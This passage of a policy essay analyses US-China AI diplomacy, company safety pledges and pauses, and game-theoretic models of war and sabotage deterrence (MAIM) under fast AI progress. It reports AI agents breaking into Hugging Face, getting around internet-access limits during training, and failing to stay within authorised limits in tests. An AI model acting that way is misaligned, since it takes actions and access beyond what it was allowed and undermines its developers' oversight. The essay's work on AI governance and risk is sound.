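The United States also depends on China for minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths. It can therefore still hurt the United States, even though it is years behind in making chips.

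Segal reports that in 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. He also quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. If they are right, the gap between most states and the leading companies is wider than the gaps among those companies.

The use of AI in AI research may matter most, and it is the hardest measure to compare. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed covers only that company. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic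 measured a share of its work and OpenAI measured the length of tasks, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead. Comparing countries would require similar figures from Chinese developers, who have as much reason as Anthropic to keep the details secret.

The leading American companies are nearly equal in what they release, but the United States and China are nearly equal only on the measure that the public sees most often. China's models are close enough for it to hope to catch up, while an American official who looks at chips can reasonably believe that waiting favors the United States. This kind of disagreement about relative strength makes it difficult to bargain over each side's share.

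### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before the recent agreements, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, as Presidents Biden and Xi had proposed the previous November. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive.

In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. At the time, the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads, and American officials estimated that China had about 500 operational ones. The two countries accepted the same restraint despite their very unequal arsenals. This was probably easy for them, since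 neither had said it wanted to let a machine make the decision.

Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments. China announced it on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), before the White House had formally done so (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

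The United States and China discussed AI again during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. The United States used them to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then told Trump in Washington that their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

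Each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the part of the American list about AI.

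| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence, but the Chinese list uses "AI". The difference hardly matters, because both versions commit the countries to so little. The dialogue is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. The list also includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on preventing and handling crises, which might matter more if an AI system caused a military incident.

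The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, a warning within an hour could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government, but one sent a week later, once lawyers had approved the wording, would be much less likely to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a limit on the talks, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

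Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be useful because a weak test in one country can let a dangerous model spread to the other. Sharing methods would still be communication, the lowest of the four degrees of agreement, because learning how a rival tests its models is very different from being allowed to test them.

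The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November went slightly further, if Bessent is right that Trump and Xi agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In China's official account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urged both countries in vague terms to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

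The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is weaker in form. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they would still have to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. Officers who fear that the enemy's AI is faster have the same motive to be less careful as developers who fear falling behind their rivals.

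This is at most mutual restraint, the second degree, and an unusually weak form of it. Neither government has agreed to build AI more slowly, let the other inspect its laboratories or share control of anything. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recommends a modest technical exchange at this stage rather than a treaty like those on nuclear arms. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

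### Why the two governments talked

Parity does not seem to have brought the United States and China to the table, since public explanations for the talks on both sides suggest that one country is ahead or gaining, not that neither can win. In May 2026, Bessent said he doubted that there would be any talks on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. Two months later, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

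Each explanation flatters the people who offer it, but in both the American lead is what matters, either because it is large enough to set the terms or because it is shrinking. Bessent himself gave some support to the Chinese view. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026)). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). A government that believes this has a reason to talk to a close rival, but a much stronger reason to try to stay ahead of it.

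The timing also counts against parity as the main cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and many people took it as a sign that China had nearly caught up. The two governments agreed to resume talks only 16 months later, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how dangerous a model could be in the hands of hackers. Bessent said in May that the talks were meant to keep such models away from "non-state actors", and the Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks repair weaknesses in their systems. Two governments can want to keep a weapon from criminals whether or not they are equally strong, as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries.

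Incidents explain the channel even better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September the United States proposed an alert system. An accident could look like an attack, and neither a stronger army nor a faster computer could remove that danger. For the same reason, though, a channel can satisfy both sides without changing the contest between them.

Trade helps explain the parts of US-Chinese cooperation on AI that danger does not. Bessent, a finance minister, has led the American side, and negotiators took up AI in the same round of meetings in which they agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two countries' trade truce runs out in January 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that good relations with Trump were its best way to do so. Promising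 to cooperate on AI is an easy way for both leaders to keep the relationship friendly. This fits the outcome of the Shenzhen summit, which produced warm words and a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

Public pressure seems to have mattered least. American states have been restricting data centres at a record pace, but local people mostly complain about electricity costs, water and noise. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has not accepted such demands. In both Washington and Shenzhen, he rejected new rules while Xi spoke in favour of cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026); The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)).

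Equality does appear in the diplomatic language. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) repeats the phrase from the American side. In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times article from a Chinese state media supplement, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained that, for China, fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other.

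Applied to AI, Wang's definition of fairness would be a promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage. There is no sign that Washington reads it that way. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China wants the United States to treat it as an equal in status, which the United States can do in a communiqué while still trying to keep China behind in chips.

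### What the companies have promised

American developers are closer to parity with one another than their country is with China, so they should be the better test of whether equals cooperate. The pace of development was the subject of a letter in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic turned it into a programme in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their laboratories.
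2. The industry coordinates how fast it moves.
3. Countries cooperate on the same problem.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Mowshowitz, however, thinks OpenAI's November agreements fall short.

Rough equality probably helps explain why one company's offer led to another's. A company far behind has little reason to copy the leader's safeguards, and a company far ahead has little reason to care whether others copy its own. But the companies matched each other on the easiest step, since giving an evaluator a desk doesn't slow down a training run. Coordinating the pace of development would slow training, and if a competitor cheated, the company that kept its word could lose first place within weeks.

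AI companies also have a commercial reason to seek an outsider's approval. Approval helps a company that wants banks and governments to trust its models, and the company gains most from it when a rival is already approved. The summer's incidents made that approval more valuable.

Evaluators could eventually support mutual inspection, the third degree, but only if they can give a company's rivals useful information. If their reports are redacted as METR's study of Anthropic was, a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

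On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as a plan for the companies to "self-police". It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Public pressure and commercial interest explain the companies' accord better than rivals' fear of falling behind. All six companies accepted the same terms, so none loses ground by complying, as one would expect from rivals with that fear. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the others, also signed, so parity at the frontier was not a condition for joining. The accord came within days of OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing training after its agents had misbehaved. Trump had rejected binding rules, and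 the companies could answer public alarm without accepting a law. As with the governments' dialogue, they kept full control of what they build.

### Pausing alone and pausing with a lead

The companies have also stopped work without waiting for one another. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports pausing some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic temporarily halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which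 had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These are the strongest examples of restraint in 2026, and parity explains none of them. Each followed an incident or a worrying test. OpenAI stopped even though the race models would predict that a company with a close rival keeps going, because a small delay could lose it the lead. Its two-week pause was short compared with the seven weeks between changes of lead, and a company whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has to worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as competitors. The pauses also applied only to particular models and kinds of training, so a company could stop what looked dangerous and continue other work.

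When no incident forces its decision, a developer may loosen its safety commitments, as Anthropic did. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

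There is a reasonable case for this condition. If Anthropic stopped while an equally capable but less careful company went on, the world would get the same technology from that company a few weeks later. But if the five leading developers all made the same conditional promise and were within a few weeks of one another, none would have to pause, however bad their safeguards were. The promise would apply only after one of them had pulled ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts much the same for hostile rivals.

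Anthropic's policy is compatible with Amodei's call for everyone to slow down, because a company can refuse to stop alone and still prefer that all companies stop, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Its rivals may be less sure of its motives, since Anthropic had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index by late September and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would have kept it in the lead. OpenAI still supported the idea of a slowdown.

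Companies that are equally advanced could instead each promise to pause if their closest competitors did the same and someone they all trusted could confirm it. Having a close rival would then no longer be a reason to avoid pausing, because the rival would pause too. The promise would also have to cover the Chinese developers, who are a few months behind.

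## What fast capability growth does to a balance

A promise to share control relies on the parties still being close rivals when they have to keep it. If AI starts to improve much faster, a follower a few months behind could become far weaker than the leader within a year. A party that expects this has a reason to act while it still can, even if its rival sincerely offers to share.

### Why a party that is losing ground may fight

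War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should suit both of them better. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to find one. One reason is that they hide their strength from each other. But two states that know everything about each other may still fight, because one of them would later have an incentive to break the deal and nobody could stop it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A threat to resume an AI race in response to cheating has the same weakness if a single act of cheating could settle the contest.

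Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful bargains fail, and that this problem is behind three kinds of war. A state may attack because its rival is growing stronger, because striking first would help it win, or because the thing in dispute would affect its future strength, as the Golan Heights did in 1967.

This example uses illustrative numbers and Powell's assumption that a war gives everything to the winner and destroys part of the prize. Two parties compete for something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Fighting settles the contest for good and destroys 20 percent of the value, so a party with a 50 percent chance of winning expects 4 from it. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer it to fighting.

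Now suppose one party is rising. Once it has risen, it will concede only what its rival could get by fighting. If the declining party's chance of winning next year is *p*, it can count on 8*p* from then on, which is worth 7.2*p* today. The most the rising party can add is all of this year's stake, worth 1. Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining party, so it does better to fight if 4 is greater than 1 + 7.2*p*, which happens when its chance of winning will drop below about 42 percent. In general, the declining party fights if it would lose more from the coming shift in power than its rival can concede today.

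A fall from 50 to 10 percent in one year leads to war, because the declining party can get at most 1.72 without fighting, which is less than it expects from fighting now. The rising party would promise an even split to avoid the war, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise, because a year later the rising party could concede only 0.8 of the remaining 10 and keep 9.2.

If the same fall takes ten years, at four points a year, the peace holds. The rising party has to give its rival 69 percent of the stake in the first year, 66 percent in the second, and so on down to 40 percent in the tenth, then 8 percent a year after that. The declining party gets 4 in total, as much as it expected from fighting, and the rising party gets 6 instead of 4. The rising party therefore has a reason to rise slowly, unless it could have risen quickly without its rival noticing.

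The result depends on how destructive fighting is. If it destroyed 80 percent of the value, an even chance of winning would be worth only 1, and the rising party could always match that by offering this year's stake. Nuclear-armed states are probably in this position, so even a sudden shift need not lead them to open war. But a declining party can "fight" by leaving an agreement or by racing with fewer precautions, which do it less damage. Patience makes the problem worse because a patient party cares more about the years when it will be weak. If each party valued next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's, a fall of four points would be just enough to end the peace.

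Powell also thinks that a prize nobody can divide is really another commitment problem. A superintelligence would be such a prize if only one party could control it. Two rivals could draw lots for it, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning a war. Both would gain by avoiding the destruction of a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to claim a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence. The risk depends on how far and how fast a lead in AI could shift the balance of power.

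### How a constant lag becomes a larger gap

The capability gap between a leader and a follower depends on how fast capability grows as well as on the follower's lag in months. If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Ratio with a one-month lag | Ratio with a four-month lag | Ratio with a seven-month lag |
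|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 |

Some current estimates put the lag of the best open models at close to four months. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. At the faster rate, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month to keep the leader from being more than twice as capable.

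The balance could change quickly. Suppose the leader's capability doubling time drops from four months to one, and the follower's does the same four months later. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 2 to 3.4 after one month, 5.7 after two, 9.5 after three and 16 after four. The follower stays four months behind throughout, and after those four months both improve at the same rate.

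Some models of AI improving itself produce even larger gaps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes one that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and by the end of the fourth year speed is infinite. On a smooth version of this path, a leader four months ahead would have computers 2 times as fast as its follower's four months before that point, 5 times as fast one month before and about 18 times as fast a week before.

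Ord shows that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than many models suggest. It requires the "generation time", the time one round of improvement takes, to shrink towards zero. He doubts that it can, because designing better ways to train a model takes months and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines might take decades. If generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can still be extremely fast, but a rival that starts a finite time behind never falls infinitely far behind in capability. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate and finally level off.

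### Why sixteen times the capability isn't sixteen times the power

Capability has no agreed units. Ord's example is the Elo system for rating chess players, which uses the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. A program that improves steadily in Elo points therefore improves exponentially in its odds of beating a given opponent. Similarly, if the ratio between two developers' capabilities rises from 2 to 16 on one scale, the difference between them rises from 1 to 4 on a base-2 logarithmic version of that scale, even though both scales describe the same capabilities.

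The same ratio between two AI systems' reliability can make almost no difference on a short task and a very large difference on a long one. Suppose one system works for 100 hours on average between serious mistakes and another works for 1,600, 16 times as long, and that the mistakes come at random. On a one-hour task, the first succeeds 99 percent of the time and the second 99.9 percent. On a 100-hour task, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 94 percent.

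Military power also needs factories, materials, weapons and people who know how to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. It adds that Fearon, in a later essay, argued that even superintelligence would struggle to attack a country's nuclear weapons, which countermeasures could protect. Political power depends on allies, laws and public consent, which a better model can't simply produce. A small advantage could still matter a lot if it exposed one critical weakness, such as a flaw in the computers that an enemy uses to command its forces.

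Combining the two illustrations requires a guess about how capability affects the odds of winning. If the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 2 to 16 within a year, and each doubling of the ratio doubles the leader's odds, the follower's chance of winning falls from 33 to 6 percent. If each doubling improves the leader's odds by only 19 percent, the follower's chance falls from 46 to 33 percent. Either fall is large enough to break the peace in the first illustration. If each doubling improves the odds by only 7 percent, the follower's chance falls from 48 to 43 percent and the peace survives. Nobody has measured this relationship, so the size of a lead in AI is weak evidence about how the leader's rivals will react.

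### What widens a lead

Ord thinks that using AI to improve AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent review of the evidence. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main question is whether a growing workforce of AI researchers could more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

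Economists use a number, *r*, to describe whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all of the research. It would if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress fades as ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A follower four months behind would then be behind by as much progress as now takes 40 months.

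These estimates come from limited data and simple models, and Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial. They also say that the gains from automating research are not yet large enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is compatible with that. Faster progress could also upset a balance of power without an explosion. Ord points out that AI could bring ten years of progress in one year this way.

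Automated research would also make computing power more important. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do expert research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. China's large supply of talented people would then do less to make up for its shortage of chips.

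A fivefold advantage in chips would speed up research less than fivefold, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose it made research 2.2 times as fast. If the leader kept a steady pace and the follower copied nothing, a four-month lag would grow to nearly eleven months in a year. The table above uses a constant lag, so in this case it understates the follower's lag.

### What lets a follower catch up

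Many researchers doubt that progress will accelerate so much. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists critics who question the assumed growth rates and others who expect limits on computing, physical processes or knowledge to slow progress. Chan and colleagues take several such obstacles seriously. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and useful data may run short in fields such as biology, where AI can't quickly test its own answers. Large training runs can take three months or more, so a developer could sustain monthly doublings only by improving a finished model or learning to train new ones much faster.

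A shortage of computing power could slow the leader and give diplomats more time without helping the follower catch up. If testing new ideas requires ever larger experiments, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in AI capabilities. Progress would then depend on who had enough chips to run the experiments, and a country with five times as many chips as its rival would keep an advantage for as long as that gap lasted.

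A ceiling would help the follower more. Suppose capability doubles every month at first and then levels off at 1,000 times its starting level. If the follower is four months behind, the leader is about 8 times as capable when it reaches half the ceiling. Four months later it is 1.9 times as capable, and after another four months it is only 6 percent ahead. Parity would return by itself unless the leader had used those months to make its dominance permanent. But Ord notes that an explosion might stall early because of limitations in the system that began it, so two rivals could get stuck at different levels.

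Followers can also learn from the leader. Imitation has helped keep the gap between the best models to a few months, but followers can only imitate what they can see. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use new research systems internally first, and that outsiders might not notice even substantial automation. If a company used its best models to build the next ones without releasing them, its rivals would have the least to copy when progress was fastest.

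Espionage could get around this secrecy, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think it would make any advantage short-lived. A stolen model would bring the thief close to the leader at once and could take over the thief's research. But the thief would still have fewer chips to run it on. If capability doubled every month, a model that took two months to steal and deploy would also be only a quarter as capable as the leader's newest one.

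Imitation and espionage mainly limit how far followers lag behind the leader in time. When progress speeds up, the same lag becomes a larger gap in capability, even if imitation and espionage work as well as before. To keep the gap small, followers would have to learn from the leader faster as AI improved, or something would have to slow the leader down.

### A shift that nobody can see clearly

A follower has to act on its estimate of the balance of power, and AI makes that balance hard to judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

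Fearon's example of this danger is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but it could not persuade the Russians that it was strong. They would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and details of Japan's plans would have helped them prepare. A developer with a powerful unreleased model has a similar problem.

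More information about a rival could sometimes make war more likely. Powell argues that as Britain learned how much Hitler wanted, it came to prefer war to satisfying him. Similarly, if inspectors found that a rival's AI research was taking off, a follower that had been willing to wait could become more willing to fight.

Inspectors might also be unable to tell whether an explosion was under way. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about how growth works, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule one out. For example, growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could lead to several very different futures.

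Even a fairly small risk of a sudden shift could lead to war. In the first illustration, suppose that a follower with a 50 percent chance of winning thinks its rival might be about to take off, which would cut that chance to 10 percent. Without a take-off, the chance stays at 50 percent. Even if the rival gives it all of this year's stake, the follower does better to fight if it thinks the probability of a take-off is above 21 percent. If the rival gives it only half, the threshold is 3.5 percent. A rival that isn't taking off may see no reason to give up more than half, and the follower may then start a war over a take-off that isn't happening.

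States have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks as harmless as research. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that either country might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The present calm may therefore depend partly on leaders not taking superintelligence seriously, but they would need to take it seriously before agreeing to share control of it.

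### Terms that could outlast the balance

A deal made between nearly equal parties has to hold after they become unequal. South Africa's settlement held partly because the old government lost its power over years. Among AI powers, the balance might shift within months, so a deal's survival would depend more on its terms.

A renegotiation clause does little to protect a party that has become weaker. In the first illustration, a party whose chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent gets 8 percent of the stake in any new bargain, whether or not a treaty entitles it to renegotiate. Intelsat's members could plan to renegotiate because the United States expected to lose some of its lead. But a leader that expects to gain would welcome the clause and wait until it was stronger to renegotiate.

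Renegotiation might work better if it began at an early sign of acceleration instead of on a fixed date. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a company's research AI does and how fast its algorithms improve. Ord proposes that developers report their generation times. The parties could agree to pause research when one of these measures crossed a set threshold, and to resume only once they had agreed on new terms. Each party would then bargain before the balance of power shifted, while it could still refuse terms it disliked.

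The talks would also have to be fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions don't speed up when technology does. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If AI capability were doubling every month, it would roughly double during a delay like that unless research had stopped.

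Staged exchanges are meant to split one large shift into many small ones. The leader takes a limited step, gives its rival something of immediate value, and takes the next step only when both have done their part. This is the ten-year path in the first illustration. Staged exchanges require a limit on how fast the leader can advance. Ord mentions limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given time, as do Chan and colleagues. Since capability has no agreed units, the parties might find it easier to limit the computing power each uses for automated research.

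This works only if small steps in capability produce small changes in power. If the follower's chance of winning stayed at 50 percent until the leader crossed some threshold and then fell to 10 percent, dividing the path into a hundred steps would not help, because one step would still contain the whole shift. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it is. A cautious follower would therefore want the leader's most valuable concessions early, and the leader would worry that the follower might take them and leave the agreement.

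Shared computing power differs from both because it can change what the weaker party is able to do after the shift. In the first illustration, the peace holds if the follower's chance of winning stays above about 42 percent, even if the leader concedes nothing extra later. Chips are also a fairly durable source of strength, because expanding chipmaking and building data centres takes years, while better software can be used almost immediately. A follower that received a large share of the world's chips would therefore keep much of that advantage while the software changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries before an explosion begins. The same reasoning would apply to China, though they do not propose including it.

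The chips would have to be on the follower's territory, or somewhere the leader couldn't easily seize them. If the follower only had remote access to data centres in the leader's country, the leader could cut it off, so the follower would again be relying on a promise. The follower would also need the models, because it could not match the leader with the same number of chips if its software were sixteen times less capable. A deal meant to preserve the balance would have to include chips and regular access to the newest models, which is close to sharing control.

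The leader's objection is that such a deal could strengthen its rival too much. Powell describes how, when two sides bargain over things that affect future power, a concession today makes the other side stronger and leads it to demand more later. Chips could create this problem. The United States might accept a transfer that kept China from falling further behind but reject a slightly larger one that let China take the lead, and neither side could be sure in advance which effect a given transfer would have. American export controls currently restrict China's access to chips. If American officials came to expect an intelligence explosion, they would have even more reason to keep those controls, and China would have more reason to insist on chips before it agreed to anything else.

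## Keeping rivals level by threatening sabotage

A follower that can't get chips from the leader may still be able to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on that ability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

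They offer MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. They predict that no superpower will do nothing while a rival turns an AI lead into lasting dominance or risks losing control of a system that could endanger everyone. Since states will be tempted to sabotage such projects anyway, they recommend making the threat clear enough that nobody has to carry it out.

### How the threat would work

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In general terms, a state that feared one would act in this order:

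1. It watches rival projects, at first by spying.
2. It warns a rival that seems close to a recursion.
3. If the rival continues, it secretly disrupts the project.
4. It moves to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on the project's facilities.
5. As a last resort, it threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The rival can back down at every step. MAIM is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act before its rival had finished its AI project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

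They think the threat can work because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, its chips come through fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have poor security. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money, which would slow a developer down. To make the standoff more stable, states would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, avoid protecting their own projects in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance, and add inspections over time.

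MAIM could give a weaker party something to bargain with. Suppose sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 and the leader has a 90 percent chance of getting it, so the follower expects 10. An attack by the follower would have a 60 percent chance of making the contest even again and would otherwise leave the odds unchanged, and the hostilities would reduce each side's payoff by 20. The follower would then expect 14 from attacking instead of 10 from holding back, so its threat is believable. The leader would expect 46 instead of 90, so it should be willing to give up as much as 44 to prevent the attack, even though the follower's AI is no better.

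If the follower would lose 30 in the hostilities, it would expect only 4 from attacking, and the leader could ignore the threat. If it would lose more than 40, even an attack certain to succeed would not be worthwhile. The follower therefore doesn't need AI equal to the leader's, but it must be able to survive the leader's response.

Countries far behind in AI could also block the leaders' projects through sabotage. The think tank IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia has no other way to compete. An agreement between the two leading AI powers might not be enough if a third country could stop both powers' projects.

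### A threshold that rivals can see

A threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows roughly what would provoke an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and concludes that its main weakness is the lack of a clear threshold that outsiders can monitor. AI is doing a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic, but no obvious point separates ordinary progress from a recursion. A state could approach a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

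A developer can also get closer to a recursion without meaning to. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. They often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows even less. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack, by contrast, is unmistakable.

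Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This is a good reply to the demand for an exact line, but a recursion may be harder to avoid than a cyberattack. A government can simply not attack American power stations, but to stay well clear of a recursion it might have to stop its own companies from improving their products.

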